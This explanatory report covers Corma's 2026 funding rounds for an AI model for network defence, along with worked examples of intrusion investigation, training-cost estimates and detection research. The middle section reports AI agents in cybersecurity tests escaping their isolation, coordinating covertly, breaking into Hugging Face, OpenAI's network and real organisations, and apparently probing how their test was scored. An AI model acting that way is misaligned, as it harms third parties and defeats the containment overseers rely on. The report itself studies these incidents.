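# Corma's $60 million seed round and its AI model for cyber defence

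## What did Corma announce in August 2026, and who is behind it?

Corma is an Israeli-American company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models to defend computer networks against intruders. On Monday 10 August 2026 it announced that it had raised $60 million in a seed round, usually a young company's first funding from professional investors. Sequoia Capital, a Californian venture capital firm, led the round, joined by two other American investment firms, Khosla Ventures and Coatue. According to its press release (Corma, 2026), the company was founded in 2025 and has headquarters in Tel Aviv and San Francisco. The release said that Corma had launched "just six weeks ago", which puts the first deployment around 29 June. It also said that the company's AI had since been deployed at Fortune 100 and Fortune 500 companies, which are among the largest in America by revenue, in healthcare,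 financial services, energy, critical infrastructure, retail and other sectors.

Companies usually raise a seed round before they have much to sell. Globes, in *Record seed round brings Talon Cyber Security $26m* (2021), described it as the stage when founders have shown that an idea can work and need money for salaries and early development, at high risk to investors. Talon's round was at the time the largest seed round in the history of Israeli technology, according to Crunchbase. Corma raised more than twice as much. It already had large customers when it disclosed the sum, which seems late for seed money.

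Alon Pluda, Corma's chief executive, told Calcalist in *Corma raises $60 million Seed to build AI* that the round had closed in early 2026. Sequoia Capital's company profile, *Corma*, also dates the partnership to that year. The investors therefore committed their money months before the August launch. Unless Corma had run earlier trials that it has not mentioned, they did so without the customer results it published when it announced the funding.

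In the months between, Corma operated in stealth, meaning out of public view. The seed round was its first disclosed outside funding, according to SiliconANGLE in *Corma launches with $60M in funding for defensive cybersecurity AI* (2026). In November, Dina (2026) reported in *Corma Series A* that Corma had raised a second round of $125 million at a valuation of $1 billion.

Corma's August announcement left out several details. It gave no valuation (Forlini, 2026, *Corma raises $60 million from Sequoia for AI trained to defend*, *Fortune*), so outsiders cannot work out what share of the company the $60 million bought. It listed its customers' industries but named no customers, and it named no founder besides Pluda. Corma also did not publish a technical report, where AI developers often give a model's size, training and test scores. The headline figures Corma gave included faster responses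 to threats at its customers and a test in which general AI models succeeded in 88% of their attacks but detected only 12% of attacks when defending. Ynetnews pointed out in *Corma raises $60 million as AI gives cyberattackers a growing edge* that nobody had independently verified these figures.

### Alon Pluda and the team

Most public information about Pluda's career comes from Globes, the Israeli business daily. He went through Psagot, a prestigious programme of the Israeli army's Intelligence Corps, and served for several years as a career officer in technical posts at Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence and cyber unit. After leaving the army in 2022, he co-founded Miggo Security. He left after falling out with his co-founders and started Corma in 2025.

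Only Globes reports Pluda's connection to Miggo. When Miggo launched in April 2024 with a product that monitors running applications for attacks, it named two co-founders, Daniel Shechter and Itai Goldman. Somaini (2024), a partner at the firm that led Miggo's seed round, credits only those two in the post *Welcome, Miggo*. Globes could still be right, because a founder who had already left might well go unmentioned at a launch. The timing also fits. Somaini says the product took about a year and a half of work, which puts its start in late 2022, the year Pluda left the army.

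Accounts differ on whether Pluda founded Corma alone. The company calls him a co-founder, while Sequoia Capital calls him the founder in *Partnering with Corma*. Sequoia, which had just invested in the company, also calls him "one of the most elite hackers in the world". He told Forlini that he took the company's name from *The Lord of the Rings*, where *corma* means "ring" in one of Tolkien's Elvish languages. An unrelated software company in Paris is also called Corma. Tech.eu wrote about it some eight months earlier in *Corma raises €3.5M to advance software license and access governance* (2025).

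Corma lists only former employers for the rest of its team. It says AI researchers from Google and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, work with veterans of Unit 8200 and of large cybersecurity companies. It claims experience in both main phases of making a language model: pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large body of data, and post-training, in which developers shape how it behaves. *יוניקורן חדש*, a Hebrew article in Globes, adds AI21, an Israeli developer of language models, as a former employer. If this description is accurate, the team has the right mix of experience for the task. But outsiders cannot look up what unnamed researchers built before, and the group is small, with 20 employees in Tel Aviv in August, according to Calcalist.

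### Foundation models and agents

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that can be used for many tasks. OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are general-purpose foundation models. Corma wants to build a specialised model, trained mainly for cybersecurity. It still calls this a foundation model, on the grounds that defending a company involves many different jobs and one model should be able to do all of them.

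A language model by itself only produces text. To do a job, it has to become an agent, a model that works towards a goal in many steps using software tools. The software around the model, called the harness, provides those tools along with instructions, a memory and limits on what the model may do. To check a suspicious login, for example, the model writes a search query, and the harness runs it in the company's records and returns the result as text. The model reads the result and writes a second query, perhaps for the same user's logins over the past month, and continues this way until it closes the case or passes it to a person.

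Corma's customers receive agents of this kind. "We sell virtual human resources," Pluda told Calcalist, and each customer decides how many it needs. Customers therefore always use a model and a harness together, so a good result does not by itself show which of the two was responsible.

Corma defines defensive cybersecurity as everything outside the security of code. This excludes finding and repairing software flaws before an attacker can use them, although that work also protects companies and general models have become very good at it. Much of the remaining work is watching live networks for intruders. This is the daily work of a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks.

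### One intrusion, from the first login to the clean-up

SOC analysts work from telemetry, the records that computers, networks and security tools produce as they run. SecurityWeek, in *Corma Raises $60 Million for Defensive Cybersecurity AI Model*, gives system events, audit logs and network traffic as examples. The invented example below, made up of ordinary steps, shows what these records look like and why an intruder can hide among them.

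An accountant at a manufacturer with 20,000 employees receives an email with a link to a fake copy of the company's sign-in page. She types in her password and the one-time code from her phone. The fake page passes both to the real site within seconds, and the intruder is in. Somaini quotes an industry saying about this kind of attack, "Hackers don't break in, they just log in." The intruder hasn't used any flaw in the company's software, so there is none for a scanner to find.

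The company's identity system, which checks that users are who they claim to be, records the login's account, time, internet address and device type, and that the one-time code was correct. A detection rule compares this record with the accountant's habits and raises an alert because she has never signed in from that address before. Nobody has had to do anything so far, because detection at this stage is mostly automatic.

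An analyst then triages the alert, which means deciding whether it needs further investigation. The analyst looks up which devices the accountant normally uses, checks whether she is travelling, and perhaps calls her. If the accountant says she has not signed in since lunch, the analyst ends all her open sessions and resets her password, which stops the intrusion within the hour.

Often it does not go that way, because there are too many false alarms. If each of the 20,000 employees signs in ten times a day, the identity system records 200,000 logins daily. Even a very good rule, one that wrongly flags only one harmless login in 2,000, would raise 100 false alarms a day, because people buy new phones, work from hotels and use services that disguise their location. Checking them at ten minutes each would take about two working days of an analyst's time every day, for one rule out of hundreds.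 The alert for the accountant's login is in the same queue, and a tired analyst may well close it without investigating.

Vendors' figures suggest how large these queues get in practice. 7AI, a Boston company that sells AI agents for this work, reported that in ten months its agents had processed more than 2.5 million alerts and completed over 650,000 investigations, or about four alerts per investigation. It said its customers saved between 30 minutes and two and a half hours on each investigation. 7AI has a product to sell and chose which figures to publish, but they give an idea of how much labour an investigation takes by hand.

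The intruder uses the accountant's account to open a desktop inside the company's network. In a shared folder, they find an old script where a technician left an administrator's password. They use that password to connect to a file server, and from there to the machine that runs the payroll. Security specialists call this movement between machines "lateral movement".

Several tools record it, each from its own angle:

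- The operating system of each machine logs who signed in, from which other machine and by what method.
- Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which companies install on laptops and servers, records which programs start and what started them.
- Firewalls and network monitors log flows: which machine contacted which other one, when, for how long and how much data passed, though usually not what the data contained.

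Almost none of these records looks wrong by itself, since administrators connect to file servers all day. The combination is suspicious because an accountant's desktop connected to the payroll machine at two in the morning, using an administrator's password that nobody had ever used from that desktop. Security tools tend to raise alerts on single steps, so the SOC may receive the chain as three mild warnings from three products, on different days and seen by different analysts.

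To join them up, most large companies copy their telemetry into one searchable store, called a SIEM ("security information and event management"). In *סטארט־אפ הסייבר שמגייס 65 מיליון דולר לפי שווי של 400 מיליון דולר*, a 2025 Hebrew report on a company that wants to replace such stores, Globes describes them as expensive and slow, and says they can take many months to become reliable. An analyst who suspects the accountant's login would search the store for everything the account did afterwards, find the connection to the file server, then search for everything the administrator's account did, and so build a timeline machine by machine. SiliconANGLE sees the particular difficulty of defence in this investigation, because an analyst has to keep faint signals in mind for weeks and stay consistent over thousands of small decisions.

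The intruder sets up two ways to get back in after someone resets the accountant's password. On the file server, the intruder creates a scheduled task that runs a program every night, and gives the task a name resembling a routine software update. The program contacts a server on the internet, checks for instructions and stops. The intruder also adds a second access key to one of the company's cloud services. Either method works without any employee's password. In Corma's own test, the models first planted a persistent threat of this kind in a simulated company and then had to find it.

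By now the intruder leaves few traces. The server can log the task's creation once, if the company has turned on that kind of logging, and the cloud service's audit log contains one line about the new key. After that, the EDR records show a program starting each night, and the firewall's log shows a connection of a few seconds among millions of others. If no rule matches any of this, there is no alert, and the SOC will find the intruder only through threat hunting, which means searching the telemetry without an alert or a question to start from. An analyst might list every scheduled task that exists on only one of the company's servers and check each one by hand.

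Dwell time is how long an intruder spends inside a network before anyone notices. A long dwell time damages the investigation as well as the company, because many companies discard their logs after a fairly short time to save on storage, as Deutscher (2026) points out in *Corma raises $125M to train cybersecurity-optimized foundation models*. Suppose the intruder first signed in on 1 March, an analyst discovers the scheduled task on 10 May, and the company keeps login records for 60 days. The dwell time is 70 days, so the record of the first login is gone. The analyst can see that someone is in the network but not how they got in, and so cannot be sure that the same way in is closed.

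Once the analyst knows enough, the SOC contains the intrusion by cutting the affected machines off from the network and disabling the accounts that the intruder used. To remove the intrusion, it deletes the scheduled task and the cloud key, resets every password that the intruder could have read, and checks the other machines for anything similar. A partial removal can be worse than none, because if the analyst deletes the task but overlooks the key, the intruder comes back through the cloud service and now knows that somebody is looking. Containment can also harm the company, for example when the SOC cuts off the payroll machine the day before payday, and if the alarm was false, that harm was unnecessary.

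Recall is the share of malicious events, or of whole intrusions, that a defender finds. Suppose the intruder in a case like this left ten malicious events in the telemetry and the SOC noticed only one, the scheduled task. Its recall would be 10% by events but 100% by intrusions, because it caught the only intrusion. A report of recall should also give the number of false alarms, since a defender who flags every login in the company has perfect recall but is useless.

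### The attacker's side of the same case

The intruder's task was different. The email may have gone to 300 employees, but only one had to respond. At each stage the intruder had a definite goal, such as getting a password to work or opening a server, learned quickly whether an attempt had succeeded, and could try something else if it had not. This difference is Sequoia Capital's main argument that defence needs its own model. Sequoia describes attack as reasoning towards a defined objective, and defence as an open-ended search for anomalies in a mass of activity that looks normal. An analyst starts a search without knowing whether there is anything to find, and if it turns up nothing, cannot tell whether the network is clean or the search was poor.

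The contrast is fair for the break-in itself, but less so for what follows. The intruder needed only one working path to get in, but then had to get every later step past the people watching, and any one of those steps could have exposed the whole intrusion. An analyst who finds the scheduled task can work backwards from it to the file server, the administrator's password and the accountant. The company also decides what its machines record, and it knows, or could know, what normal activity on its network looks like, which the intruder has to guess. These advantages help little, though, if nobody reads the records or if three warnings about one intruder go to three different people. Even large companies lack the staff to read all the records continuously and connect them, and Corma proposes to give that work to a model.

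## Why did investors put in $60 million, and what can that sum buy?

Training a model for cyber defence costs a great deal before it brings in any revenue. Sequoia Capital and Khosla Ventures have publicly explained why they invested. Coatue, the third investor, made no statement in the August announcement.

### The investors' reasons

In Corma's press release, Shaun Maguire, a partner at Sequoia, said that AI agents give attackers "a structural speed advantage" and that Pluda's hacking talent, combined with Corma's research, helps companies fight back. Vinod Khosla, the founder of Khosla Ventures, expects automated attacks to threaten hospitals, infrastructure and national security, and he thinks defenders need entirely new methods.

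Khosla's reasoning would justify investing in almost any serious company in this field, and his firm has backed several. In March it led a $40 million round for RunSybil, whose agents break into customers' software, with permission, to find its weak points. In *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI’s first security hire*, Khosla told Goldman (2026) that he looks for technically ambitious founders working on large unsolved problems. His firm also owns part of Exaforce, whose agents sift telemetry for SOCs, according to Security MEA's *Exaforce Secures $125M Series B to Scale Real‑Time AI Cyber Defense*. Exaforce and Corma compete for much of the same work, so Khosla Ventures can profit whichever wins. Its investment in Corma therefore shows more confidence in AI for cyber defence than in Corma's method.

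Sequoia Capital made a fuller case in its post about the partnership. It says general models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos can find and exploit unknown software flaws, and any model with a harness can write deceptive emails for almost nothing. Sequoia thinks defence has not kept up because general models are trained mostly on text, with very little telemetry such as logs. It doubts that the large AI developers will rebuild their training to fix this. A company that did so could train its model against attackers in simulated networks, and the resulting model would be faster, cheaper to run and free from other developers' restrictions.

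Much depends on whether the large developers stay out of Corma's market. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of Mythos to organisations that look for flaws in important software, which is more than Corma's whole seed round. That work is mostly code security, which Corma leaves out. But if Corma shows that large companies will pay for other kinds of cyber defence, its bigger rivals will have a reason to follow. UA.News' *Startup Corma raises $125 million at a $1 billion valuation*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, already lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft among the companies in this market.

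Sequoia's point about restrictions has also weakened somewhat since August. AI developers block many requests that look like hacking, including some from defenders studying an attack. In October Anthropic expanded a programme that gives vetted security professionals its most capable models with fewer blocks. These users still need Anthropic's approval, whereas a company that owns its model does not. But Corma's customers hire agents, so they also depend on a supplier.

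Sequoia and Khosla Ventures hold shares that gain value if customers and later investors believe these arguments, so readers should treat their statements like a seller's claims. Both firms did back the arguments with their own money. But venture firms expect many of their investments to fail and a few to cover the losses, so they may invest a large sum in a company they think will probably not succeed.

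### What happened between April and July

Because the round closed in early 2026, the investors had almost certainly decided before the events that made their case look strong in August.

On 7 April Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Mythos found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance. This was strong evidence for the first half of Sequoia's argument, that general models had become very good at attack. The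 results did not show whether such models could find an intruder in a company's logs.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

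The attack itself took a few days. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the sequence:

- On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face passwords and keys that users had accidentally made public, and shared them with the others.
- On 11 July agents used two previously unknown flaws to extract secrets from Hugging Face's servers and run commands on them.
- By 12 July they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers.

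From 13 July, agents also moved further into OpenAI's own research network, where they eventually gained full control of one group of machines.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. OpenAI (2026) credits Hugging Face's security staff and their AI agents with detecting and stopping it on their side, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack only on 20 July, after an alert on 19 July. Yet one of its teams had seen agents passing messages and reaching the internet in late May, and the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant those observations were. The problem of scattered warnings described in the previous section thus occurred at one of the world's leading AI companies. Sequoia could fairly cite OpenAI's delay as support for its argument. Hugging Face's response counts partly against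 that argument, since its team coped using existing AI models.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, a model took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* later reported that a wider review had raised the count to four.

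These smaller break-ins may be better evidence for Corma than the attack on Hugging Face. The earliest dated from April, the models used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords, and the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had noticed nothing. It seems that ordinary companies can miss even a simple attack by an AI model. But better passwords would have prevented some of this at a fraction of the cost of a new foundation model, and it is impossible to tell how common the problem is from three organisations that models reached by accident.

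### An unusually large seed round

Corma's seed round was much larger than usual. *VC Startup Fundraising Benchmarks From 1000 Rounds* (Walker, 2026) covers software companies that raised money in the first half of 2026 and used Carta to manage their share records. Their median seed round was $4.1 million, at a valuation of $24.3 million, so Corma raised almost 15 times the median amount. It also raised more than the median Series A, usually a company's second main round, which was $14.4 million, and the median Series B after that, which was $25 million.

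AI companies attract much larger sums than other startups. They took more than 60% of the venture money that companies on Carta raised in the first quarter, according to Carta's *State of Private Markets* (2026). Corma's $60 million is modest for a company that calls itself an AI laboratory. Fortune (2025) reported seed rounds of $200 million each at Lila Sciences and Periodic Labs, which apply AI to scientific research.

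Other AI security companies raised larger sums in 2026. Armadin, whose chief executive Kevin Mandia had sold his previous security company to Google for $5.4 billion, raised $189.9 million, which SiliconANGLE's *Kevin Mandia’s Armadin raises record $189.9M to develop AI-driven cyberattack simulation software* (2026) described as an industry record. Kai, which came out of stealth a day later, raised $125 million. Its business is closer to Corma's, with agents that analyse telemetry and can cut off affected machines, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity startup Kai raises $125M to build agent-driven AI security platform* (2026).

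| Company | Stage | Sum | Business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corma | Seed | $60 million | A model and agents for defending networks |
| Armadin | Seed and Series A combined | $189.9 million | Agents that simulate attacks on customers |
| Kai | Seed and Series A combined | $125 million | Agents that monitor networks and respond to threats |
| Exaforce | Series B | $125 million | Agents that investigate alerts for SOCs |
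| RunSybil | Not stated | $40 million | Agents that test running software by attacking it |

Armadin, Kai and RunSybil announced their funding rounds between 10 and 18 March, weeks before Anthropic revealed Mythos. Investors had evidently decided by then that AI would change cybersecurity, and Corma was one of several companies to benefit. *So Far, 2026 Is A Solid Year For Cybersecurity Startup Funding* (2026), based on Crunchbase data, puts investment in privacy and security startups at $10.6 billion for the first half of the year, but only $4.4 billion of that came in the second quarter, about 30% less than in the first.

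### What $60 million can train

Forlini reported that Corma planned to spend the money on hiring and on more data and training for its models. The company has not published a budget, but a simple rule gives a rough estimate of training costs.

A language model contains parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and learns from tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or part of a log entry. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make the model's prediction, a multiplication and an addition. It then needs about four more to work out how each parameter should change. This gives:

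**training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

The costs below assume that a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens, using chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rent for $2 an hour. At $4 an hour, the costs would double.

| | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 7.2 × 10²³ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Chip-hours | 500,000 | about 4.4 million |
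| Cost of one run | $1 million | about $9 million |
| Time on 1,000 chips | 3 weeks | 6 months |

The $60 million would comfortably cover one training run at either size. But one run of a 700-billion-parameter model on the same data would cost about $88 million if every parameter were used for every token. Corma's investors therefore need a fairly small specialised model to do better at defence than general models whose developers can spend far more.

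Customers began using Corma's first model around 29 June. Even if the money arrived on 1 January, the training run in the last row of the table, with 70 billion parameters on 1,000 chips, would have taken until then, leaving no time for anything else. Corma may have used more chips, trained a smaller model, begun before the round closed or started from a model that someone else had trained.

The final run is only part of the cost, because developers first try many settings on smaller test models, and some large runs fail. If the tests and failed runs cost three times as much as the final run, the total is $4 million for the smaller model and $35 million for the larger one.

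Reinforcement learning, in which the model acts and developers reward good outcomes, adds the cost of simulated companies for the model to practise in. Those in Corma's test contained dozens of security tools. If such a simulation costs $5 an hour to run and each attempt takes two hours, a million attempts would cost $10 million, excluding the chips that run the model. Twenty employees at $400,000 a year each, including taxes and office space, would cost another $16 million over two years.

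On these assumptions, the smaller model would use up about $30 million in two years and the larger one $61 million, slightly more than the whole round. The real figures could easily be half or twice these estimates, which also leave out the cost of data and of serving customers.

Serving customers may eventually cost more than training, because the agents work around the clock. The manufacturer in the earlier example has 200,000 logins a day. If each login record is 200 tokens long, reading them all once takes 40 million tokens a day. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens, so this would cost $1,000 a day, and logins are only a small part of a company's telemetry. A 70-billion-parameter model on rented chips would need just under four hours of one chip's time for the same job, or about $8.

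This supports Sequoia's claim that a company with its own model can run it more cheaply, although the comparison favours Corma. The $1,000 is a retail price for using one of the strongest models at the time, while the $8 covers only the chip and assumes it runs at full speed. Any company could make the same saving by running an open-weight model of the same size without cybersecurity training, so Corma still has to show that its specialised model does the job better.

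### The second round

Corma announced its $125 million Series A on 16 November. NEA, an American venture capital firm, led the round, and all three seed investors took part, according to Globes, which cites Corma as the source of the $1 billion valuation. The round was almost nine times Carta's median for a Series A, and the valuation was more than twelve times the median. Exaforce was valued at $725 million when it was raising its Series B and had around 20 customers.

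The seed investors probably made a large profit on paper. Corma has not disclosed what share their $60 million bought, but the median share sold in a seed round in Walker's data was 18%. If the $1 billion valuation includes the new money, the Series A investors bought an eighth of the company, which would have reduced an 18% stake to just under 16%, worth about $158 million. NEA's decision to invest is better evidence of Corma's progress than anything the seed investors have said, because NEA had no earlier stake to protect and presumably saw customer results before it paid.

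Globes still put the workforce at 20, now counting both Tel Aviv and San Francisco. It also reported an unsourced estimate that annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of current subscriptions, was in the tens of millions of dollars. If that revenue were $30 million, each employee would bring in $1.5 million a year, and investors would have valued Corma at 33 times its revenue. That valuation would make sense only if sales kept growing very quickly.

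Corma says it would be growing faster if it had more computers. It told Globes that it had increased its server capacity 24-fold since August to meet demand. PYMNTS's *Corma Raises $125 Million to Scale AI Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes a blog post in which Corma mentions a waitlist and calls finding enough computing power one of its biggest challenges. Corma has not said how long the waitlist is or how much capacity it started with. If it had begun with 50 chips, it would now have 1,200, which would cost $21 million a year at $2 per chip per hour. That could take most of its revenue, and would explain why a company with 20 employees needed another $125 million so soon.

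In the same post, Corma links the demand to a wave of software flaws and breaches in October, which it says the industry calls "Black October". On 21 October alone, developers learned of a critical flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites, and another flaw in Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers. LiteLLM, a tool that passes requests to AI models, reported a security incident the same day. UA.News also reports that interest in Corma grew after these events.

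Corma's agents could help in the days before a company installs a fix for such a flaw, by spotting intruders who have already used it to get in, though Corma does not sell the fixes themselves. Many security chiefs will have wanted help spotting intruders after October, and some would have bought it from any supplier that seemed credible. The rise in demand is therefore weak evidence that Corma's agents work better than others.

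## What is Corma building, and how can a model be trained to defend a network?

Corma has said more about the agents it sells than about the model inside them. According to SiliconANGLE, the agents work through the customer's existing security tools, and companies take them on much as they would a new employee. Sequoia Capital says they fill roles in security operations, identity management, cloud security and network security. In the intrusion described earlier, one agent could therefore question the accountant's login, trace the administrator's password from machine to machine and revoke the extra cloud key. Large companies often split that work among three teams. Pluda told Calcalist that these "virtual human resources" do not replace the customer's own security staff.

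According to Sequoia, one customer's chief information security officer, the executive responsible for a company's security, was walking his dog one evening when a Corma agent warned him of a pending attack through his Garmin watch. He confirmed once, and the agent shut the attacker down before he finished the walk. If this account is accurate, the agent investigated and left the decision to act to a person, at least in this case. A watch shows only a few words, so he must have relied almost entirely on the agent's judgement. Sequoia does not name him or his employer, or say what the agent shut down.

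Corma also says that its agents "continuously learn the environment around them", which could mean two things. The harness might save notes, such as that the finance team works late at the end of each month, and show them to the model when relevant. Or Corma might adjust the model's parameters by training it on each customer's data. CyberSecTools' *Corma AI Workforce*, a product directory entry, lists this training as an option, along with installation on the customer's premises. A directory entry is weak evidence, but both options would appeal to banks and utilities that do not want their telemetry to leave their premises.

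### What is known about the model

Sequoia gives the fullest account of the training. It describes telemetry that general models lack and large-scale reinforcement learning in copies of company networks, with security tools and background noise included. It also says that self-play suits the problem, but does not explicitly say that Corma uses it.

Corma has not disclosed the model's size, its architecture or the source of its training data. The source of the data is the most puzzling, because companies rarely share their logs. *Next-Generation Cyberattack Detection with Large Language Models* (Chagna and Goldschmidt, 2026) describes Loghub, the main public collection, as 19 datasets totalling just over 77 gigabytes. At four characters per token, that is about 19 billion tokens, or roughly 0.1% of the 15 trillion assumed in the cost estimate above. Corma had no known customers before the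 end of June, so its first model probably learned from telemetry that it bought, obtained from partners or generated in its simulated networks. The model must also have learned from a lot of ordinary text, since the agents have to follow instructions and explain themselves to people.

It is also unclear whether Corma built its model without using an existing one. Globes reports that Corma develops its language models "from scratch", rather than relying on those of Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) uses "pre-training from scratch" to mean training a new model on billions or trillions of tokens. It counts further training of a finished model on a large body of specialist data as fine-tuning. But a startup that trained an open-weight model on telemetry for months might still loosely say that it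 had built its own.

Globes seems to rule out that Corma started from an open-weight model, because it mentions DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download, but that wording is the newspaper's own. In Corma's press release, Pluda uses "from the ground up" to describe the workforce of agents that defenders need, while Calcalist uses it to describe the model. Pre-training a new model would have been affordable, at about $1 million for a single run of an eight-billion-parameter model. If Corma did start from an open-weight model, however, competitors could start from the same one.

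Corma has not published its methods, which may be quite different from the ones below. These come from other researchers and cover the two kinds of training Sequoia describes: using telemetry to learn what normal activity looks like, and using practice to learn how to respond to an attacker.

### Learning normal activity from logs

An intruder with a stolen password may not break any rule that a security tool checks, but will probably do things the account's owner never does. A model trained to predict normal activity should assign those actions a low probability. This training needs few or no examples of attacks, which are scarce.

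King, Trindade and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGFM*, trained such a model to find lateral movement between machines. The team works at Cybermonic, an American security company, and George Washington University. Their method adapts the way language models learn from sentences:

1. **Draw the network as a graph.** Each machine is a point, and each recorded connection or login is an arrow from one machine to another. Where the logs allow, the arrow carries details such as the type of connection and the number of data packets.
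2. **Take random walks.** Starting from one machine, a program picks one of its recorded connections at random, moves to the machine at the other end and repeats the process. The result is a list such as "accountant's desktop, file server, printer". The researchers treat each list as a sentence and each machine as a word.
3. **Hide some of the words.** The model has to guess the missing machines and connection details from the rest of the walk. The researchers hide or alter up to 70% of the words at first and later only 15%, so the model learns roughly which machines belong together before it learns finer patterns.
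4. **Practise on the last word.** In a second round of training, the model sees a walk that ends at the machine where a connection starts, and predicts where that connection will go.
5. **Score new connections.** The less likely the model finds a connection, the more suspicious it is.

For connections with recorded details, the model multiplies the probability of the details by the probability of the destination. Suppose the details of a connection from the accountant's desktop have a probability of 0.2. If the destination is the office printer, which the model gives a probability of 0.3, the connection scores 0.06. If the destination is the payroll machine, with a probability of 0.00005, the connection scores 0.00001. The payroll connection is 6,000 times less likely, so it goes near the top of the analyst's list, even though the intruder used a valid password.

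The hardest of the team's three tests used 14 days of logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory, covering 15,600 machines and about three million connections, of which only 439 were malicious. Each system ranked the connections from most to least suspicious, and the team scored the rankings by average precision. This score takes the share of connections that are malicious from the top of the list down to each malicious one, then averages those shares. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would have scored about 0.0015 here. CyberGFM scored 0.76, while Argus, the best of four earlier systems, scored 0.23.

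CyberGFM scored 0.9994 and Argus 0.9817 on another common measure, the chance that a random malicious connection ranks above a random harmless one. This small difference in score matters a lot to a SOC that has to check the list from the top. The test contained about 300,000 harmless connections, so on average a malicious one had around 180 harmless ones above it in CyberGFM's list and around 5,500 in Argus's.

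CyberGFM also had the highest average precision on the two smaller networks, with 0.90 against 0.78 on the network of 976 machines and 0.99 against 0.92 on the network of 50. It has only 2.57 million parameters, and training it on the Los Alamos data took a little over three hours on a single chip, so learning what is normal on one network can take very little compute.

However, this design represents each machine only by an identifier, so the model cannot score connections involving a machine that was not in its training data. When an employee gets a new laptop, the company has to retrain the model, and a model trained at one company is useless at another. Corma says its model works across many companies, which would require a way to recognise a machine, such as one used for payroll, by what it does.

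The tests probably overstate how well CyberGFM works, too. The researchers drew the harmless training connections from the whole period, including the days during and after the attacks, because many machines first appeared in the logs then, whereas a real defender has only past records. The researchers also knew which connections were harmless. A company that trains on its own logs may unknowingly include an intruder's connections, which the model would then learn as normal.

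Chagna and Goldschmidt, of Coventry University, built a model that reads the log entries themselves. They took 19 million log entries from eight simulated companies and grouped them into about 44,000 sessions, each a series of entries that share a machine, process or user, with no gap of five minutes or more. They adapted Qwen2.5-3B, an open-weight language model, by adding new parameters, about 1% of the total, and training only those. For each session, the model writes a summary, lists anything unusual, rates the risk and recommends what to do. Expert rules and existing detectors produced the answers it learned from, so it may do little more than imitate them.

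To make the system fast enough for live use, the two researchers trained a model one-sixth the size to copy the larger one. The smaller model reads a session of 500 log lines in at most half a second, and they estimate that analysing an organisation's logs would cost $10 to $50 a day. They do not report how many attacks it detects. They left out the usual scores because these can mislead when attacks are rare. For example, in a test with 2,000 attacks among 10,000 samples, an earlier model called LogBERT flagged only 56 samples, all of them harmless, but was still 79% accurate because it classified nearly everything as normal.

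That is a good reason to distrust accuracy, but the paper could have reported recall and false alarms instead. Its LogBERT test may also be flawed. The model found no attacks in any test that included harmless samples, but it flagged a third of the attacks when the test contained only attacks. Adding harmless samples should not make a detector miss attacks it would otherwise catch.

CyberGFM ranks connections well, but it is trained on only one network and cannot explain its scores. The Coventry model can explain its output and could in principle read another company's logs, but there is no evidence yet that it finds intruders. Corma's agents would need to find intruders on different companies' networks and explain their findings. They would also have to decide what to do about a suspicious connection, because unusual activity is often harmless. A new backup server, for example, contacts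 dozens of machines for the first time.

### Learning to respond through practice

In reinforcement learning, a defender learns from the consequences of its own decisions. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, set out how this works for networks, based on a workshop with 25 specialists from universities, companies and governments. At each step the defender receives an observation, which is the part of the network's state that it can see. It chooses an action, such as scanning a machine or restoring it to a clean copy. It then receives a reward, a number that is higher for better outcomes. Training adjusts the defender to increase its return, the sum of all future rewards:

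**return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …**

Here r₁ is the reward for the next step, r₂ the reward for the step after it, and so on. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The size of each reward determines how cautious the defender becomes. Hicks and colleagues give sample values of −2 for a compromised machine, −1 for restoring a machine and +0.1 for leaving things alone. Suppose the defender suspects one machine, and an intruder there would stay for ten more steps, with a penalty of 2 at each step. Ignoring the discount, restoring the machine loses 1, while doing nothing gains 0.1 and risks losing 20. Restoring is therefore the better choice if the chance of an intruder is above 5.5%, although at that threshold about 17 of every 18 restored machines would have had no intruder. If the penalty for restoring a machine were 10, the threshold would be just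 over 50%.

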